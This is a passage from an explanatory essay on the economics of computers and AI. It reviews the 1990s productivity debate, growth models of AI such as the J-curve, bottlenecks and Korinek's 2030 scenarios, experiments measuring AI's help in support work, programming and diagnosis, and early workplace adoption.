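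The surge after 1995 weakened this explanation further. The official figures showed faster productivity growth in wholesaling, retailing and finance, where the missing output was supposed to be. Fernald and Ramnath (2004) found that most of the acceleration in TFP occurred outside the production of computers, software and communications equipment. They still found a substantial acceleration there when they included only sectors whose output is arguably easy to measure. Better statistics did affect the figures somewhat, since the government began to count software as investment only in 1999.

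### Were computers overrated?

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in 1998 that computers had done little for productivity because of flaws in computers themselves. He thought they were of limited use in many services, each increase in speed and memory was worth less than the last, and much of what people did with them produced nothing of value. Many expensive computer projects also failed. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that year that companies abandoned 42% of their information technology projects before completion.

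When productivity growth picked up, Gordon argued that the improvement came entirely from computer manufacturing. Output per hour in that industry had grown by about 25% a year before late 1995 and by 35% a year after that, while the industry's share of business output had risen from 0.9% to 1.5%. Multiplying each growth rate by the matching share shows that the industry added 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth before late 1995 and 0.5 points after, a rise of 0.3 points. Gordon first estimated that the whole economy's trend growth in productivity, excluding the effects of the boom, had also risen by 0.3 points, which left no improvement to attribute to the use of computers.

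This view became harder to defend as new data arrived. Revised figures raised Gordon's estimate of the trend acceleration to about 0.5 percentage points, more than computer manufacturing could account for. After 2000 the contribution from computer manufacturing shrank, yet the economy's productivity growth increased. In 2004 Gordon argued that the internet and the rush to replace old systems before the year 2000 had been one-off events, and that later innovations would be second-rate. By 2006 he correctly expected slower growth than Jorgenson and colleagues did.

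Some industries also fit his description. Retail banks bought an average of two personal computers per employee between 1995 and 1999, and banks and hotels collected large amounts of customer data without finding a productive use for it. Productivity growth slowed in both industries, and the McKinsey Global Institute judged that the added convenience for customers was too small to change that result. Computers had different effects in hotels and drug wholesaling, so a general verdict on whether they are overrated would not describe both industries.

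### Time to reorganise

Studies of individual firms give the best evidence that reorganisation takes time. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, then at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania, compared the growth of computer capital and output at 600 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. "Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth", an early version of the study, found that computers contributed to growth even from one year to the next. The final version, published in 2003 as "Computing Productivity", covered 527 firms. It found that computers added about as much over one year as one would expect from any sensible investment, and up to five times as much over five to seven years.

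Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that the extra gain came from slow and costly changes that go with computers, such as new procedures and training. In a separate 2002 paper with Timothy Bresnahan, they combined data on computers with a survey of how large firms organised work. Computers were associated with higher productivity particularly at firms that had given employees and teams more say over their work.

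Neither study was an experiment, so the figures may overstate how much computers contributed. A firm whose management is improving may buy computers and reorganise, but grow faster partly because of the better management. Errors in the records of a firm's computers would also lower the estimated effect more over one year than over seven, which could explain part of the widening gap.

The uncounted spending was large. Oliner and colleagues cite an estimate that American firms invested about $1 trillion a year between 2000 and 2003 in things the national accounts did not treat as investment, such as brands, some kinds of research and better organisation. That was nearly as much as all the business investment the accounts did include. When they added their own estimates of this hidden investment to output, they found that productivity grew faster in 1995 to 2000 than in 2000 to 2006, the reverse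 of the official figures. Uncounted investment is also the idea behind the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first falls and later rises.

Industry data only partly support the reorganisation explanation. Productivity growth in industries that relied heavily on information technology in 1995 rose by 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than in other industries over the following decade. But the industries that relied on it most heavily in 2000, after the investment boom, gained no more than others in the next five years. If a payoff reliably followed investment after a few years, it should have appeared in those industries. The 2001 recession, which hit technology firms hard, may have obscured the payoff, or firms may have spent much of the late-1990s money on replacing systems and keeping up with new software.

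### Why Europe gained less

European firms could buy the same computers as American firms, yet productivity growth in western Europe slowed after 1995. One possible reason is that European laws made it harder to open large stores or change people's jobs. Another is that American firms were better at using the technology. Nick Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen distinguished between these explanations in "Americans Do IT Better" (2012) by studying workplaces in Britain, where American-owned and other firms operate under the same planning rules, labour laws and wage levels.

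"Americans Do IT Better" compared workplaces in Britain owned by American multinationals with those owned by other multinationals and by British firms. The American-owned workplaces got more output from a given increase in computer capital, and the difference was greatest in the industries behind the American productivity surge, such as retailing and wholesaling. The comparison with other multinationals matters because any company that succeeds abroad is likely to be better run than the average local one.

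To check whether American firms had picked out British workplaces that were already good with computers, Bloom and colleagues looked at takeovers. Workplaces became better at turning computers into output after American firms bought them, compared with workplaces that other multinationals bought. The researchers then matched data on computers in several European countries with their own survey of management. American firms were quicker to promote and reward good employees and to deal with underperforming ones, and these practices accounted for most of their advantage.

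This makes it unlikely that regulation alone held back Britain, which had fairly flexible labour laws. Stricter rules may have mattered more elsewhere in Europe. Takeovers also aren't random, and an American buyer may bring other things along with its personnel policies, such as better software or access to a larger supply network.

### The dynamo and the computer

Paul David's comparison with electric motors implied that computers would raise productivity only after firms had rebuilt their work around them. The retailers and wholesalers fit this pattern well. Wal-Mart's competitors had to copy its stores and warehouses as well as its scanners, much as manufacturers had needed new factories as well as motors.

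The timing fits less well. David and Wright reported that computers provided 0.56% of the services of American business equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990. They judged that computers had spread about as far by the late 1980s as electric power had in factories around 1900. The productivity surge from electricity began about twenty years later, so a strict parallel would put the computer surge in the late 2000s. The computer surge began around 1995 and was over by the late 2000s. David and Wright had warned against this sort of prediction, since similar numbers may be a coincidence and the path of a technology depends on decisions not yet made.

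Triplett objected that computer and electricity prices had behaved too differently for the comparison to be useful. Computing power became more than two thousand times cheaper in about 45 years, whereas electricity began to get cheaper only in its fourth decade. Firms soon replaced their mechanical calculators, while factory owners kept their shafts and belts for decades. Triplett argued that firms computerised their most valuable calculations early and then used cheaper machines for less and less valuable work, so there was little reason to expect a large delayed gain. He published this in May 1998, more than two years after the productivity surge began. Computer prices probably do not explain the delay, because a cheaper computer does not make it cheaper to rebuild a warehouse.

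David's argument also does not explain much of the computer surge. According to Jorgenson and colleagues, labour productivity growth rose by 1.21 percentage points between 1973–95 and 1995–2000. More efficient production of information technology contributed 0.34 points, and greater investment in it contributed 0.61. Only 0.28 points came from TFP growth in the rest of the economy, where most gains from better-organised work would appear.

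The surge of the 1920s was also broader than the computer surge, which lasted about ten years, and its effects lasted longer. It reached almost every group of manufacturing industries, and David and Wright credit it with starting an era of high growth that continued into the 1970s.

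## What economic models say about delay and bottlenecks

Motors and computers took a long time to raise productivity, but history alone can't show how much of the delay came from slow reorganisation and how much from work the machines couldn't do. Economists separate the two causes by modelling the effects of each on its own. For AI, the results depend heavily on the assumptions. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who projected that AI would raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios reach economic growth of 18% a year. Both divide the economy into tasks, and they disagree mainly about which tasks AI will do and how soon.

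### Investment that the accounts miss

National accounts rarely record complementary investment such as new procedures and training. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how this affects measured TFP. While a firm is developing new procedures, the accounts count its employees' hours as an input but don't count the procedures as output, so measured TFP is too low. Once the procedures are in use, they help produce extra goods, which the accounts record without counting the procedures as an input. Measured TFP is then too high, and a graph of it over time looks roughly like a J.

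A hypothetical wholesaler of machine parts uses €10 million of labour and equipment a year to produce €10 million of output. When it adopts AI, it moves some employees from serving customers to redesigning how the firm orders and stores its stock. This work costs €1 million in each of the first two years and €0.5 million in the third. Each euro spent adds 30 cents to output in every later year.

| Year | Redesign work (€m) | Extra output from earlier redesign (€m) | Recorded output (€m) | Measured TFP (before AI = 100) |
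|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 9.0 | 90 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 9.3 | 93 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10.1 | 101 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 10.75 | 107.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.75 | 10.75 | 107.5 |

Recorded inputs are €10 million every year, so measured TFP falls by 10% and then climbs to 7.5% above its starting level. Complete accounts would count each year's redesign work as output and the use of earlier redesign work as an input. In year 2, output would then be €10.3 million (9.3 plus 1.0), and so would inputs (10 plus 0.3). The two totals match in every other year as well, so true TFP never changed. The wholesaler made a good investment, but the recorded accounts show a slump followed by a boom because they leave out the redesign work.

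Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level, after adjusting for the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software. That the correction was still upward after decades of business computing suggests that firms were still putting more into hidden investment than they were getting back from it. An economy can stay on the low part of the productivity J-curve for a long time if the technology keeps improving and firms keep reorganising around it.

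The model implies that measured productivity rises first where a tool fits into existing work and looks worst where firms are rebuilding most, though it doesn't rank industries by name. A bank halfway through replacing its systems could have poorer figures than a bank that has done nothing. But a firm that wastes €2 million on a failed AI project also has poor figures for the first two years, so a dip in measured productivity doesn't prove that a boom will follow. The only ways to distinguish the two cases are to measure the hidden investment or wait to see whether gains follow.

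### Adding up the savings

In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total productivity by about 0.71% within ten years. He used Hulten's theorem (1978), under which a fall in the cost of running one small part of the economy raises total productivity by roughly the saving multiplied by that part's share of spending. He estimated that AI would affect 4.6% of the economy's tasks and cut their cost by about 15.4%, and multiplied the two figures.

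Acemoglu based both inputs on the evidence available at the time. He started from an estimate that AI could affect about a fifth of tasks. He kept only 23% of those, because a study of computer vision had found that automating the rest would cost more than it saved. He took the cost saving from two early studies of language models used for writing and customer support. Useful AI agents that could finish long tasks did not yet exist.

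Newer figures make Acemoglu's ten-year total look low. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) do a similar multiplication. They assume that in mid-2026 AI affects 14% of tasks, that people use it for those tasks 10% of the time, and that it raises productivity by 35 to 57% when they do. These gains are 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms, and labour earns 60% of income, so the lower estimate is 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30, or about 0.25%, and the upper one is about 0.38%. AI would already have delivered between a third and a half of Acemoglu's total. These inputs are rough too. The 14% comes from records of Claude use, and the 10% is a judgement based on surveys in which 18% of American firms used AI.

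Most higher estimates use the same kind of arithmetic with different inputs. In 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. The arithmetic becomes less reliable as the gains grow, because it relies on Hulten's theorem, which is exact only for small changes. The arithmetic also leaves out new products and faster research.

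Models that add up AI's savings across tasks give the clearest ranking of sectors. In *AI and Trade*, Yıldırım starts from experiments in which AI raised productivity by 14 to 55% on suitable tasks, then adjusts for each sector's exposure and each country's adoption. In the European Union, the projected gains over ten years are largest in information and communication, finance, and professional services, and much smaller in farming, construction, and hotels and restaurants. This ranking follows almost directly from the exposure scores, so errors in those scores would distort it.

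Yıldırım's model bases the delay on how earlier technologies spread, without explaining what causes it. In the slow scenario AI spreads like electricity, in the medium one like personal computers and the internet, and in the fast one like mobile phones. Faster diffusion helps countries such as Sweden and Ireland most, because they have large knowledge industries and are already well placed to adopt AI. Bulgaria and Romania gain less, so faster diffusion could widen the gap between countries.

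Trade spreads some of the benefits of AI across countries. If American firms use AI to produce software more cheaply, a Bulgarian factory can buy the cheaper software even if it uses no AI itself. Ireland, which trades heavily, gains almost as much from other countries' adoption as from its own, while France gains little from adoption abroad. But a country that adopts slowly also loses customers to foreign firms whose costs have fallen. Yıldırım estimates that the EU's share of world income would fall by 2.5 to 4.1% if it lagged behind its trading partners, and would stay about the same if it kept pace.

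### One fast task and one slow one

The insurer's claims handlers could at most double their output, however quickly AI read the papers, because they still had to phone customers and make decisions. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to whole economies in "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2019). A task that AI can't improve may become a bottleneck, limiting total output because improvement elsewhere can't replace it.

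How tight the limit is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch from one thing to another when relative prices change. At an elasticity of 0.5, making one task 10% more expensive than before, relative to another, reduces its relative use by only about 5%. Imagine an economy with two tasks of equal weight and this elasticity. AI multiplies the output of the first task by A and leaves the second alone. Total output is then:

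Y = 1/(0.5/A + 0.5)

Before AI, A and Y are both 1. If the first task improves tenfold, Y rises to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. A hundredfold improvement raises Y only to 1.98, and an unlimited one to 2. Most of the gain therefore comes from the first tenfold improvement.

Those figures assume that nobody changes jobs. If workers can move, some switch from the fast task to the slow one, and a tenfold improvement multiplies output by 2.3 instead of 1.8. The ceiling also rises from 2 to 4, because nearly everyone eventually does the slow task, doubling the amount of it that gets done. Two thirds of the maximum gain therefore depends on workers changing occupations, which can take years even when the software is ready.

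Spending moves towards the slow task too. If workers stay in their current tasks, the tenfold improvement makes the fast task so abundant that its price relative to the slow task falls to a hundredth of what it was. People use ten times as much of it, but its share of spending falls from 50% to 9%. If workers can move between tasks, the shift is smaller, but the slow task still ends up with 76% of both spending and workers.

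Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many musicians as it did two centuries ago, but the musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or they will find other work. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Nursing and childcare face the same pressure. The name is slightly misleading, since society as a whole can afford more of everything, including concerts.

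On this account, the sectors that AI can automate change first. Their output rises and their prices fall, while they become less important in the economy. Sectors that depend on physical work or personal contact change later, and meanwhile take a growing share of money and workers. In slides for the Bank of England about an economy where AI is as capable as people, Korinek gives the "human touch" as an example of what would remain scarce.

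Charles Jones calls bottleneck tasks weak links. Jones (2026), *AI and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody has become 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, used a model with weak links to study past American growth. They found that machines had improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at individual tasks. At three points a year, the machine's advantage takes about 24 years to double. Much of the gain from automating a task comes from the machine's later improvement, which is another reason for delay. Around half of past growth came from automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti.

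The argument's weak point is the elasticity, which nobody knows well. Korinek and colleagues also use 0.5, a value that goes back to a study of three broad groups of occupations, but they note that other estimates range from below one to above one. Jones and Tonetti assume a value lower than 0.5. If the elasticity were 2 in the economy with two tasks, a tenfold improvement in one task would multiply output by 4.3 even if no workers changed tasks, and further improvements could raise output without limit. The elasticity is probably higher over long periods. A hospital can't replace night nurses with software this year, but one designed around automatic monitoring might need fewer of them.

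### When the slow tasks speed up

The same equation also supports the case for very rapid growth. The ceiling of 2 exists because AI leaves half of the economy untouched. If the slow task also improved tenfold, output would rise tenfold. If AI took over most of the slow task, leaving only 10% of the economy untouched, the ceiling would be 10, and if it left only 1% untouched, the ceiling would be 100.

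Automating one more task is therefore worth much more near the end than early on. Going from 50% to 60% automated raises the ceiling from 2 to 2.5, while going from 90% to 99% raises it from 10 to 100. In the working paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that hold back output, which delays the large gains. Someone who expects machines to take over those tasks by 2035 can accept the same mathematics and still predict explosive growth.

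*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites results from Jones and Tonetti's model in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become visible some time after 2100. In the model's fastest scenario, where the rest of the economy improves as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30% by then because he or she expects automation to happen sooner than Jones does. Past growth is a reasonable basis for estimating how bottlenecks work, but it is much weaker evidence about when AI will be able to do the remaining tasks, since no earlier machine could do such a wide range of work.

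AI could also remove bottlenecks indirectly, by doing research. This might produce robots that can lay bricks or care for patients, and better AI systems that speed up research further. Aghion and colleagues showed that this kind of feedback can, under some assumptions, make growth accelerate without limit. But some research tasks are slow. A drug trial has to wait for patients to respond, and a new battery has to go through its charging cycles. Mathematical proofs don't require a laboratory and can be checked by computer, which is one reason to expect AI to transform mathematics well before medicine.

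Korinek and colleagues find only a small effect from faster research. In their most extreme scenario, AI makes the economy 32% larger by 2030, and research spending grows in proportion. If that increase in spending lasted, it would eventually raise the stock of useful ideas by about 10%, but this would take decades, and the gain by 2030 is only 0.6%. The result follows largely from how they built the model. In it, faster research makes people more productive but does not automate anything further, so the model cannot produce runaway growth. They acknowledge this and call their figure a likely lower bound. The figure is therefore weak evidence about whether AI could remove its own bottlenecks.

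### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* combines the adding-up method with bottlenecks and follows displaced workers as they look for new jobs. Korinek and colleagues divide American workers into two groups. The 62% in management, professional, sales and office jobs do cognitive work, which AI can affect. The rest, such as builders and drivers, do work that AI can't affect. Firms may use AI to help workers with a task or to replace them on it, and some automation creates new tasks for people.

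The table gives the main assumptions and results for the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of occasions when people use it on them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain each time | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each one automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
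| **Results** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

These are scenarios, not forecasts, and Korinek and colleagues assign them no probabilities. In the modest scenario, AI's effect on TFP is about the same as in Acemoglu's estimate, but it occurs by 2030.

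In the substantial scenario, AI does 12% of the economy's work (30% × 40%). Multiplying that 12% by the log gain of 0.45 and by labour's 60% share of income gives a TFP gain of about 3%. GDP rises by much more, because firms also build more computers and other equipment to do the work they have automated. The capital stock is almost 14% larger than without AI.

Adoption matters as much as ability in this calculation, because the model multiplies one by the other. Suppose AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario, but people used it on only 20% of suitable occasions instead of 60%. The same arithmetic then gives a TFP gain of about 5% instead of 14%. Korinek and colleagues assume a speed of adoption instead of modeling what determines it, so the model cannot show whether capable AI agents would speed up their own adoption.

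Wages follow Baumol's pattern. In the extreme scenario, builders and drivers earn a third more than they would have without AI, because the economy needs more of their work and AI can't supply it. Cognitive workers earn less, and many can't find jobs. The model assumes that these workers have more trouble changing occupation than unemployed workers usually do, which seems reasonable when a large part of the workforce is trying to switch at once.

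Wages also depend on how quickly firms can build data centres and other equipment, and slow construction can delay growth without protecting workers. Korinek and colleagues assume fairly fast construction, because investors worldwide can finance computing capacity and builders can complete it in a year or two. If capital responds much more slowly, GDP in the extreme scenario rises by 21% instead of 32%, and the average wage falls to 9% below its path without AI.

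Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults. The median respondent expected AI to match skilled professionals on six of eight listed tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of the work it could do. When Korinek and colleagues put the answers into the model, the median result was GDP 8.6% higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario. Opinions varied widely, though, and about 30% of respondents thought AI would save no time even on tasks that suited it.

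The three scenarios start from the same figures in mid-2026 and differ little before the end of 2027, so small effects on productivity and jobs so far are consistent with all three. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists think it could become clear in the next year or two which scenario the economy is following, although unrelated economic shocks could hide the early signs.

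The model is less informative about differences between particular jobs and places, because it has no regions and treats all workers within each of its two groups alike. Computer programmers and licensed practical nurses both count as cognitive workers, although the St. Louis Fed's survey found that programmers were far more likely to use AI at work. The model also omits robots. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they assume no rapid progress in robotics, an assumption that is harder to defend for later years.

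## Experiments that measure AI's help with particular tasks

Economic models need estimates of how much AI helps with particular tasks, and most of these estimates come from experiments. The best experiments assign access to AI at random, because people who choose to use it may already be faster or more motivated than their colleagues.

### Office and support work

*Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026) puts the usual gain on a single task at 14 to 40%, based mainly on three studies.

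In "Generative AI at Work" (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents at a large software firm. Agents with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 35%, while the most experienced gained little or nothing, apparently because the assistant's suggestions spread the best agents' methods to everyone else. The firm introduced the assistant in stages rather than at random, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than a randomised trial would give.

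One of the 40% figures comes from a 2023 study by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, which found that ChatGPT cut the time people needed for professional writing tasks by 40% and raised the quality of the results by 18%. The gap between the two studies is wider than it looks because this one measured time and the other measured output per hour. Someone who needs 40% less time for each document can write 67% more documents per hour.

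Some of the 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants in the third study were given GPT-4. On work that suited the model, they finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced results of 40% higher quality. On work outside the model's abilities, consultants who used it were about a fifth less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it. The researchers called the uneven boundary between these two kinds of work the "jagged technological frontier". A firm that gives its staff AI for everything gets a mixture of the two results, which depends partly on how well the staff can tell which tasks suit the model.

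Gains also tend to be smaller outside the laboratory. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, found gains of about 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in field experiments, which study people doing their normal work. Gains were generally lower still in natural experiments, where researchers study a change that a firm or government made for its own reasons.

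The review classes a task as complex if it scores high on at least three of four features: the knowledge it requires, how unclear its goal is, how much it depends on other tasks, and how much context the worker needs. More than 70% of the experiments used simple tasks. On these, novices usually gained most, but some of them may have pasted in the AI's answer unchanged. On complex tasks, the studies have mixed results on whether weaker or stronger workers benefit more. The published averages are therefore a better guide to simple tasks, such as drafting a press release, than to complex ones, such as running a merger.

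### Programming

Between February and June 2025, METR tested AI on more complex work in a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers who contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and expected to finish most of them in an hour or two. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to make them faster.

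The slowdown surprised many people because AI systems could already complete software tasks of similar length on their own. METR (2025) worried that readers would take it as proof that AI was not generally useful. The slowdown is compatible with AI systems' success on those tasks because it applied to experts working on projects they knew well, with the tools of early 2025.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second METR trial, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial returned and 47 new ones joined. A negative figure in the table means tasks took less time with AI.

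| METR's trials | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later estimates are consistent with no effect. METR thinks they probably understate how much AI helps, because many developers had become unwilling to work without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50% of those who did held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The trial therefore missed many of the cases in which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred more people. Developers who worked on something else while an AI agent was running found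 it hard to record how long a task had taken.

METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. People give much larger figures when asked directly. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2. METR doubts that the effect is that large, with good reason, since the developers in its first trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

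### Diagnosis and work in the laboratory

AI has done very well on difficult medical cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study of the diagnostic system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* that October. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the research, describes the test. The researchers turned 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. A physician or an AI system starts with a short description of the patient and then asks questions or orders tests. Another AI model has the case file and reveals a finding only on request. The researchers score the final diagnosis and add up what the visits and tests would have cost.

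MAI-DxO simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and choose the next question or test. Most medical AI systems instead receive all the symptoms, laboratory results and scans at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly. General physicians diagnosed 36% correctly with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without them, according to Park's Korean news report *Better than a doctor* (2026). On cases from American emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

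In real hospitals, specialists or teams usually handle cases as hard as those in the journal. Park credits this objection to the technology site TechCrunch. A fairer comparison might well narrow the gap. The cases are also unusual by design, while most patients have something common or nothing serious.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes another study in *Science*, from April 2026, in which researchers in Boston tested an OpenAI model on real records of cases that an emergency department had already treated. They graded its diagnoses at three points between the patient's arrival and admission to the hospital, and it matched and often outperformed doctors. The model worked from written documentation alone, as Smithsonian magazine notes, so somebody had already spoken to the patients, examined them and recorded what mattered.

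Both headline results compare AI with doctors, so neither measures how much AI improves a doctor's work, which a hospital that keeps its doctors would want to know. A doctor might overrule a correct suggestion or accept a wrong one, as some of the consultants with GPT-4 seem to have done. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should provide better evidence of how much AI helps doctors.

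The exercises also leave out the physical part of medicine. When MAI-DxO orders a blood test, the result appears at once. In a hospital, a nurse has to draw the blood and a laboratory has to analyse it. A better diagnostic system doesn't speed up either step, though it may order fewer tests.

A trial of practical laboratory work found much less benefit from AI than the office studies did. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. AI may still have had some effect, and later models may do better, but the gains measured in writing or customer support may not carry over to work that people do with their hands.

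### From a faster task to a more productive firm

Much real work is messier than the tasks in experiments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six AI models on everyday tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them ranked first on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Epoch is only one employer, and AI might more easily meet the standards of a call centre or an accounts department.

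People also change what they do once they have AI. METR distinguishes between AI's effect on the tasks people did before, its effect on the tasks they do now, and its effect on the value of their work. Suppose a programmer uses AI to build, in one hour, a chart of office coffee consumption that would have taken 20 hours by hand. AI made the task 20 times faster, but that figure overstates the benefit, because the programmer would never have spent 20 hours on the chart, and it may be worth less than the hour it took. An experiment that uses only the old tasks understates the benefit, because it misses useful work that previously took too long to be worth doing.

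Checking AI's work uses up some of the time saved. Hazan cites a 2026 study by the software company Workday, which found that reviewing and correcting AI's output took up 37 to 40% of the time it seemed to save. The imaginary insurer's handlers lost a smaller share, because they replaced 40 minutes of reading and writing with ten minutes of checking. At Workday's rate, they would spend about 15 minutes checking and save about 25 minutes per claim instead of 30.

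How much people check an AI's work depends partly on who is liable for mistakes. A participant in an experiment who submits a wrong diagnosis or a bad business plan harms nobody, but a doctor who misses a cancer may be sued, and so may the hospital. If the doctor remains responsible whatever the software recommends, repeating most of the work can be sensible, in which case even a very accurate system saves little time. Clearer liability rules could therefore increase the time saved even if the AI does not improve.

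Even work that needs no correction may have to wait for somebody else. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed about 700,000 workers at 718 firms through records of their code, projects and meetings from January 2021 to March 2026. It compared firms that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or never. After firms adopted AI agents, programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more batches of code for review. The number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

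Much of the extra code was delayed in review, where another programmer reads it before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and more of the code needed revision. Economists include this kind of bottleneck in their models, but here AI also made the slow step harder by adding more code that needed fixing. The study was not a randomised experiment, so the figures could be wrong if early adopters were already changing differently from other firms. The figures are also averages across everyone at a firm, including programmers who seldom used the tools.

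Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found a similar pattern with much larger effects. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and software releases by 30%. More apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match. Some of the additional software may not have been worth much to anyone. New apps also take time to find users, so the gain could come later.

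Published experiments lag behind the technology. Rogelberg (2026), in *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*, reported the slowdown METR found in January 2026, at least six months after the trial finished collecting data. The April study of emergency cases used a preview version of OpenAI's o1 that had come out 19 months earlier. These delays usually make AI look less capable than it is at publication. They matter less for findings about review or liability, because a new model does not automatically remove either.

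METR has since tried a design that does not require anyone to work without AI. In the pilot study described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them to use one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This gain is in addition to whatever Opus 4.6 already contributed. The task also had one clear goal and a score that a computer could measure, and a better model is most likely to help with tasks of this kind.

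## Workplaces and professions that changed early

Firms that have reorganised around AI can show what experiments on single tasks leave out. In three of the most detailed recent studies, AI companies examined their own customers or staff.

### Three ways of bringing in AI

For *Working with AI* (2026), three Anthropic researchers conducted 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. They chose the companies for variety, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, and included hedge funds, law firms, trucking companies and manufacturers more than a century old. The study's percentages therefore describe these companies and not the wider economy.

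The companies brought in AI in three ways. The first was top-down automation, in which managers choose a process and have someone build a system for it. One law firm that did this ended up with "zombie" apps that the intended users hardly touched, according to *AI paid off where companies rebuilt the organisation* (2026), from the Czech site AI Founders. Another law firm returned to its old process after staff objected to the new one, the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times reports in *Firms can build AI systems but can't get them adopted* (2026). Orders from above can make experts fear for their jobs or suspect they are being watched, and the firm usually needs those experts to make the system work.

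The second was bottom-up experimentation, in which employees build what they need. *Anthropic's surreal record of AI shaking up the workplace* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a chemical plant inspector who had never programmed but made software to monitor filtration rates. Of the roughly 100 pieces of software built with AI that Anthropic's researchers could classify, 80% automated work that someone had been doing by hand, such as updating spreadsheets, and the rest replaced existing software.

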